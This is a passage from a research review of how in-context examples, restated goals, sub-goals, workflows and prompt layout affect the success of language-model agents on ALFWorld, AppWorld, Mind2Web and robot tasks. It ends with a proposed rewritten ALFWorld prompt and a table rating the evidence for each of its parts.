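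To find out what made the sub-goals useful, Jung and Jung gave a ReflAct agent the plan but left it reflecting on the final goal. On ScienceWorld with Llama, the plan raised success by 1.9 points, from 25.6% to 27.5%. Having the agent reflect on its current sub-goal added another 6.1 points. This suggests that a restatement helps more when the agent has to use it at each step than when it is only in the prompt. But 6.1 points is about 13 of the 211 tasks, and each agent had only one run, so the difference could be due to chance.

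In one of their transcripts, a Llama agent with the plan had to boil mercury and was told to reflect on the final goal. It reached a furnace and switched it on, then wrote the same reflection for its last five turns and never heated the mercury. A restated goal also becomes part of the history, so the model can copy it along with the inaction that followed it. The agent that named its current sub-goal also struggled with the furnace, but it kept trying different actions and succeeded.

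#### When restating the goal is too vague

The plan's content also matters. In a task to melt caesium, one plan was to take actions to increase the caesium's temperature. This mostly repeats the goal, and the agent found a furnace but never used it. With a second plan, to find a heat source and apply heat, the agent succeeded. When Jung and Jung told the planner to include the necessary operations, GPT-4o solved 72% of tasks that involved changing a substance's state, such as by boiling or freezing it, up from 56%. Llama did slightly worse with the same instruction, apparently because it couldn't turn the extra rule into a correctly ordered plan.

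Restating the goal therefore doesn't supply missing knowledge, such as the commands that most of Verma and colleagues' mismatched prompts left out. It would help more if the agent knew the command but had started doing the wrong task.

Sub-goals could also carry an example's goal into the current task. Jung and Jung's heating example uses generic steps such as "Heat the object at the heating appliance". An agent can't copy a specific object, such as an egg, from that step, but it could still copy the heating when the current task is to cool something. Their ALFWorld examples matched the task type, so they didn't test this.

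### Manus's to-do list

Manus, a commercial agent, has used the same idea. Ji describes how it created a file called todo.md for complex tasks and rewrote it as it worked, ticking off finished items. A typical task took about 50 tool calls, and rewriting the file kept the objectives near the end of the prompt so that the agent would not drift off topic or miss a goal buried in the middle. Ji gives no measurements, and distance alone did little harm in the trading simulation described earlier. But a to-do list also records progress, so it could help in the same way as StateAct's state line or SGG-ReflAct's sub-goals.

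Three months later, in *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, Ji estimated that updating the list had taken perhaps a third of the actions in some tasks from the spring of 2025. For a task with 50 tool calls, that would be about 17. StateAct's goal line adds much less overhead because the model writes it in the same output as its next action. It adds perhaps a dozen tokens per step for a short household task, and more for a detailed shopping request.

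Manus has since replaced the file with a separate agent that manages the plan. If that planner doesn't see the main agent's examples and history, it should be less likely to adopt a goal from them. The main agent could still fail to follow a correct plan.

Manus also restates the goal when it summarizes a long history. Ji found that summaries were more reliable when the model filled in a fixed form instead of writing freely. The form has fields for the files the model changed, the user's goal and the point where it stopped, so the summary includes the goal even if it leaves out the original request.

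## Changing, moving or removing the examples

Besides restating the goal, a developer can change the examples by choosing ones closer to the current task, removing their details, moving them, labeling them or dropping them. Most tests of these changes show which prompts work better, but few show whether anchoring is the reason.

### Choosing similar examples

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-4o on AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and so on. They collected examples by having the agent attempt training tasks and keeping the attempts that passed the benchmark's checks. The agent then retried the unsolved tasks with those solutions as examples, until 141 tasks had a solution. For each new task, the software found the solved task with the most similar description and put its trajectory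 in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Tasks solved | Tasks solved in every repeated run | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 21.9 |
| One handwritten, the same for every task | 50.6% | 40.5% | 14.6 |
| One chosen at random | 58.9% | 43.5% | 14.8 |
| The most similar one | 64.0% | 57.1% | 13.4 |
| Two chosen at random | 58.9% | 45.8% | 13.8 |
| Two chosen together to cover the task | 65.8% | 61.3% | 11.5 |

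The most similar example raised success by 29 points over no example. Its lead over the handwritten example is 16 points in the paper's introduction but 13 in the results table. A random trajectory from the agent's own past work already beat the handwritten example by 8 points, so most of that lead doesn't come from similarity. Similarity added another 5 points, or only 2 when measured differently. It mattered more for reliability, raising the share of tasks solved every time by about 14 points.

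The random examples in AppWorld must usually have shown a different task, yet agents scored 24 points higher with them than with no example. In ALFWorld, performance collapsed with mismatched examples. One likely reason for the difference is that the AppWorld prompt told the agent how to look up the documentation for any command, so it didn't need the examples to learn the commands. That fits the view that missing know-how caused most of the ALFWorld collapse.

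A similar example helps because it tends to use the same apps in the same order as the current task. But the similarity could also make a difference between the tasks easy to miss. For example, one AppWorld task is to request $13 from a friend on Venmo, a payment app. If the closest example showed an agent sending money to a friend, an agent that copied that action would pay the friend instead of requesting payment. AppWorld would fail this run because its checks reject unwanted changes.

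The software compares task descriptions because the new task has no solution yet to compare. In ALFWorld, if the new task is "put a cool tomato on table", the software might therefore rank the example "put a hot tomato on table" above "put a cool mug in cabinet", although the mug example has the right plan. Xiong and colleagues describe similar cases, in which a stored record looks similar to the new task but leads to a dissimilar result. They call using such records "misaligned experience replay" and suspect that deleting them explains part of the benefit of pruning an agent's memory. Where a developer can sort tasks by type, it would be safer to match the type first and use similarity only to choose among examples of that type.

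### Showing a few steps at a time

In Gupta and colleagues' tests, each extra example trajectory added about 100,000 tokens per task because the software resends the examples before every action. Using two trajectories instead of one raised the average cost by 40%.

Their lower-overhead alternative was to show snippets. After each step, the software searches the stored trajectories for thoughts similar to the agent's latest one. It puts at most two matches at the very end of the prompt, each showing the matching step and the next one, and removes them once the agent has acted. Snippets generally raised success with little overhead, but not when added to the best pair of full examples. There, success stayed at 65.8% on the standard tasks and went from 38.7% to 38.2% on a harder set with unfamiliar apps.

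Snippets could reduce anchoring or make it worse. They show the agent less of another task's plan, and only briefly, but they appear after the current goal and just before the next action. The software also searches for snippets based on the agent's own reasoning, so if an agent with a cooling task writes that it needs to heat the tomato, the software will fetch examples of heating. Nobody tested either effect in AppWorld. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) also considers which part of a demonstration to show, and when, but for robots, which may make hundreds of decisions in one attempt.

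### Replacing details with placeholders

One remedy for agents copying objects from examples is to remove the objects. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had a language model read past trajectories from a website and extract recurring routines, or workflows, such as searching for a product. The model replaced specific values with general names, so "dry cat food" became "{product-name}". The agent then received these workflows instead of full examples.

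On Mind2Web, an agent running on GPT-3.5 chose the correct button or field 39.0% of the time when given workflows and 34.0% when given retrieved full examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that full examples bias an agent towards page elements like those in the examples. The comparison comes close to measuring copied content, but they didn't check whether the wrong choices resembled the examples. The workflows were also shorter and covered smaller tasks, and either difference could have improved accuracy.

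A second comparison better isolates the effect of the placeholders. The researchers used simple rules to make another set of workflows, removing duplicates and invalid steps but keeping the concrete details. On Mind2Web, GPT-4 chose the right element 50.6% of the time with the abstract workflows and 49.5% with the concrete ones. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on realistic websites, the agent solved 35.5% of tasks with the abstract workflows and 35.6% with the concrete ones. Abstraction by itself therefore seems to have made little difference.

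Workflows can mislead an agent too. The GPT-4 agent with workflows scored 57.3 for choosing the right action, while an older agent without them scored 60.6. Wang and colleagues think the workflows sometimes led the agent into steps that didn't suit the page, and note that agents had trouble telling when to depart from a workflow.

Other researchers have written similar prompts for ALFWorld. In *ExpHarness* (2026), a model reads up to five successful trajectories of one task type and writes numbered steps with placeholders for the object and the receptacle. *MemRL* (2026) prompts a model to write a script of three to five high-level steps without detailed actions.

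Neither format removes the operation. A workflow for heating tasks still has heating as its central step, so it could stop an agent from picking up the example's apple but not from taking a tomato to the microwave. A developer could make the operation a placeholder too, but the plan would then be little more than "find the object, do what the task requires, put it in the right place", and the agent would have to get its commands from somewhere else. A script that leaves out detailed actions has the same weakness. There is also little sign that names in the examples' thoughts did harm, since removing them slightly lowered every model's score in Verma and colleagues' tests.

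It may be better to repair an example than to generalise it. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that most memory systems give the agent a past success without checking whether its commands still work and its assumptions still hold. The paper argues for a fixed procedure that keeps the structure of the old task and rewrites the commands that no longer work. This would handle changes such as ALFWorld's from "put" to "move", but the repaired example can still show the wrong goal.

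### Replacing examples with written guidelines

Guidelines go further than placeholders because they replace the worked example altogether. In *Can we only use guideline instead of shot in prompt?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 answered practice questions, compared its answers with the correct ones, and wrote advice based on each comparison. It then merged the advice in groups of five until one list remained. The test questions came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

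| Type of question | Three examples with reasoning | Guidelines only |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 87.6% | 89.5% |
| Logic | 88.4% | 93.9% |
| Understanding a text | 87.3% | 88.1% |

The comparison gives the guidelines an advantage, because they drew on a quarter of all the questions, while the other prompt had only three examples. A prompt with all the practice questions and their answers did much worse on logic, at 65.7%, but it included no reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested single answers, so their results don't show whether guidelines can direct an agent through forty steps.

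#### A robot's demonstration and its written version

A test with a current model suggests that they can. In *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents control simulated robot arms directly, looking at camera images and choosing each movement. The tasks include stacking cups, assembling parts and loading laboratory equipment. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra ten attempts at each of five tasks it could sometimes complete, and scored the share of subtasks it finished.

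| What the agent received | Average score | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 53.5% | $27.60 |
| A recorded success at the same task | 73.0% | $30.55 |
| Written advice based on that recording | 62.5% | $30.76 |
| The advice, revised after ten graded attempts | 72.0% | $22.75 |

The recording included every action and image. Converting it to text at first lost about half of its benefit, but revising the text recovered nearly all of it. The revised text also cost the least per attempt, though that figure excludes the ten earlier attempts needed to write it.

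With 50 attempts per row, the one-point gap between the recording and the revised advice is too small to be meaningful. The 19.5-point gain over the baseline would be barely distinguishable from chance if attempts were scored only as success or failure, but they could earn partial credit, which makes the gain stronger evidence.

Written advice can help even when it is based only on failures. Astra had failed all five attempts at a sixth task. Advice based on those failures led to three successes in five attempts, and a revised version led to five in five.

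Each demonstration showed the same task the agent had to do, so the experiment did not test conflicting goals. Neither the recording nor the revised advice reduced the number of attempts in which the agent wrongly declared success, which was 12 with the recording, 13 with the revised advice and 12 with neither. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* cites a study with a weaker result, in which a single demonstration gave no overall gain when a language model controlled the robot directly.

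*World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar conversion with a stricter rule about details. One part of the system writes a document from a single demonstration, another practises with it, and a third revises it until the agent succeeds repeatedly. The document may refer only to objects' roles and their positions relative to each other, and an automatic check keeps out facts specific to the simulator. This should prevent an agent from reaching for where the cup stood in the demonstration. But the document still describes one task, and an agent given a different task could follow it just as closely.

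### Moving the examples

In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) put the same five examples at the start or end of either the system prompt or the user message containing the question. They tested ten open models on eight tasks, including sorting news stories, answering exam questions and summarising articles. They compared accuracy with that of a prompt with no examples, and counted how many answers changed when they moved the examples from the usual position, the start of the user message.

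On average, the models did best with the examples at the beginning of the system prompt. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy was 18 points higher with the examples in that position than with no examples. The worst position was usually the end of the user message, after the question. Moving the examples there changed more than 30% of answers on question-answering tasks without making them more accurate. When a small Qwen model sorted news stories, moving the examples changed up to 45.5% of its answers.

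The size of the effect on accuracy is unclear because the paper gives its upper limit as 6, 20 and 50 points in different places. Larger models generally changed fewer answers. The best position for the examples also varied, and Llama 3 70B did far better on arithmetic problems when they came after the question.

ReAct already puts its examples before the task, which is the better default according to these averages. Moving them from the user message to the system prompt would be easy, but it might give an example's task line too much authority, since some models prioritise the system prompt when instructions conflict. Cobbina and Zhou's examples always showed the same task as the question, so their experiment can't show whether placement affects how often a model pursues the example's task instead of the current one.

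### Marking the examples

Developers can also tell the agent what the examples are for. Gupta and colleagues introduced the real task as "the actual task you need to solve using a fresh environment". To show which parts of the example the agent could reuse, they added that the interface was the same but that the example's email addresses, access tokens and variables no longer worked.

Sharma and colleagues went further by describing the recorded actions as past data and the scene as new. Before each action, the agent had to say whether anything in the earlier run was relevant, or write "Prior run: none". In one attempt, a beam came loose, which had not happened in the demonstration, and the agent correctly reported that the earlier run didn't help. But neither team compared prompts with and without its warning, and the warnings covered outdated details and circumstances, not an outdated goal.

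In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 characters, such as a comma, a hash sign or a line break, as separators between otherwise identical examples. The choice of separator changed MMLU scores by 18 to 29 points on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored between 33% with a question mark and 79% with an at sign. It averaged 69% across all the characters, so a few bad separators must account for most of that range, and the problem is usually less severe than the range suggests. On a set of school science questions, the Qwen model's scores varied by less than two points.

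Adding a line that named the separator raised average scores by 1.5 to 28 points, depending on the model and the test. Line breaks and exclamation marks worked well without that line. In a task that required looking up a word in the prompt, a Llama model also paid more attention to the right entry when line breaks, rather than spaces, separated the examples. Clear boundaries seem to help a model find the relevant part of a prompt, so they might help an agent find its own task line. The study didn't test longer markers, such as tags or headings, and it didn't include agents or conflicting goals.

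Labeling an example may not stop a model from copying it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. In three models with fewer than half a billion parameters, between 71% and 91% of the increased tendency to repeat the call came simply from the call being in the prompt. Marking the call as failed made repetition slightly more likely. Models this small are a poor guide to current agents. With larger models, Camassa and Shiller's warning about who had written the earlier replies helped in five of six cases.

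None of these experiments tests the obvious label, "example only, do not pursue this goal", with an example whose goal differs from the current one. The label adds about ten tokens, so it may be worth including anyway, but developers shouldn't count on it. Su and colleagues cite prompting guides from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as collections of practical heuristics. Such advice can raise accuracy in general without making an agent less likely to pursue an example's goal, so it should be tested separately for that.

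Varying the examples' goals has slightly better support. In Verma and colleagues' work, prompts with one example of each task type did little harm, though variety may not be the reason. The drawback is that the extra examples make the prompt longer.

### Removing the examples

Removing the examples prevents an agent from copying them, and many recent ALFWorld studies use prompts with no demonstrations. One such prompt, printed in *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), contains the task, the number of steps taken, the most recent actions and observations, the current observation, and a list of the commands the game currently accepts. The agent reasons and then picks a command from the list.

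The software rebuilds this prompt at every step, so the task line always appears near the top and old actions drop out. The prompt must fit in 2,048 tokens, and two of ReAct's examples would fill more than half of that. The list of commands also shows the agent how to word its actions, which is part of what examples do. An agent standing at the fridge with a tomato can see the exact wording of the cooling command. It still has to choose between valid commands, and the list may include the heating command when it reaches the microwave.

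Peng and colleagues report 97.4% success with a small Qwen model and a variant of this prompt that adds a subgoal. The model had first practised ALFWorld tasks through reinforcement learning, so this result is not evidence that removing examples helps. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how much success depends on such training, using a similar prompt in rooms that were absent from the training tasks.

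| Model | No ALFWorld training, no reasoning | No ALFWorld training, with reasoning | After imitating experts | After their full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.9% | 39.3% | 79.9% | 91.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 10.9% | 57.0% | 83.8% |

Without training, these models did badly, and the results don't show how much examples would have changed that. The small models Ferraz and colleagues tested usually did much better with matched examples, even when the prompt listed the forms of all the commands, so removing examples would probably hurt an untrained small model. Leading models may not need examples, but these studies didn't test any.

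Training doesn't remove the influence of demonstrations either. Liu and colleagues trained their models on expert trajectories, which moves the examples from the prompt into the model's weights. An agent can also pick up habits from training, like the agent that kept searching rooms in the order it had learned. Those habits are harder to fix because a developer has to retrain the model rather than edit a prompt.

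### A rewritten ALFWorld prompt

The prompt below combines the more promising changes for the task of cooling a tomato. The software would fill in the parts in brackets at each step.

```
You are playing a text game set in a house. Give one command at each step.

FORMS OF COMMAND
go to (place); open (container); take (object) from (place);
move (object) to (place); clean (object) with (sink);
heat (object) with (microwave); cool (object) with (fridge); use (lamp)

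FINISHED EXAMPLES FROM OTHER HOUSES
These tasks are over. Use them to see how tasks work, not to choose a goal.

The example task is to cool an object and put it somewhere. The agent searches likely places for the object, takes it to the fridge, cools it, and then moves it to the place named in the task.

Example task: examine an object with a lamp.
Search likely places for the object and take it. Go to the lamp and use it.

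CURRENT TASK IN THIS HOUSE
Put a cool tomato on table.

Recent steps: [last few commands and replies]
Latest reply: [what the agent sees now]
Allowed commands: [the game's list for this step]

Write the current task again, then your reasoning, then one allowed command.
```

Nobody has tested this prompt as a whole, and the support for its parts varies widely.

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An example of the right task type | Strong for success in ALFWorld |
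| A second example with another goal | Indirect, from prompts with one example of each type |
| Forms of command and allowed commands | Supply what most mismatched prompts lacked; no separate test |
| General names instead of specific objects | A small gain on one set of web tasks and none on another, in Wang and colleagues' tests |
| A short description instead of a trajectory | Worked for robots after revision, in Sharma and colleagues' tests; risky for weaker models |
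| Examples before the task | Better on average in Cobbina and Zhou's tests, which had no agents |
| Headings and line breaks | Line breaks did well in Su and colleagues' tests; headings untested there |
| The warning not to take a goal from the examples | No direct test in these studies |
| Only recent steps in the history | Common in trained agents; mixed results elsewhere |
| Writing the task again | Mixed, with gains in ALFWorld and losses in WebShop |

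The riskiest change is replacing full trajectories with descriptions. These descriptions cover whole tasks, unlike the basic-skill examples that didn't work for Prasad and colleagues' agents, but they leave out the searching, the failed attempts and the game's replies. If the model hasn't been trained on ALFWorld, a developer could replace the first description with one full trajectory of the right type and keep everything else. If the software can't identify the right type, one short example of each type is safer than two examples that might both be of the wrong type.
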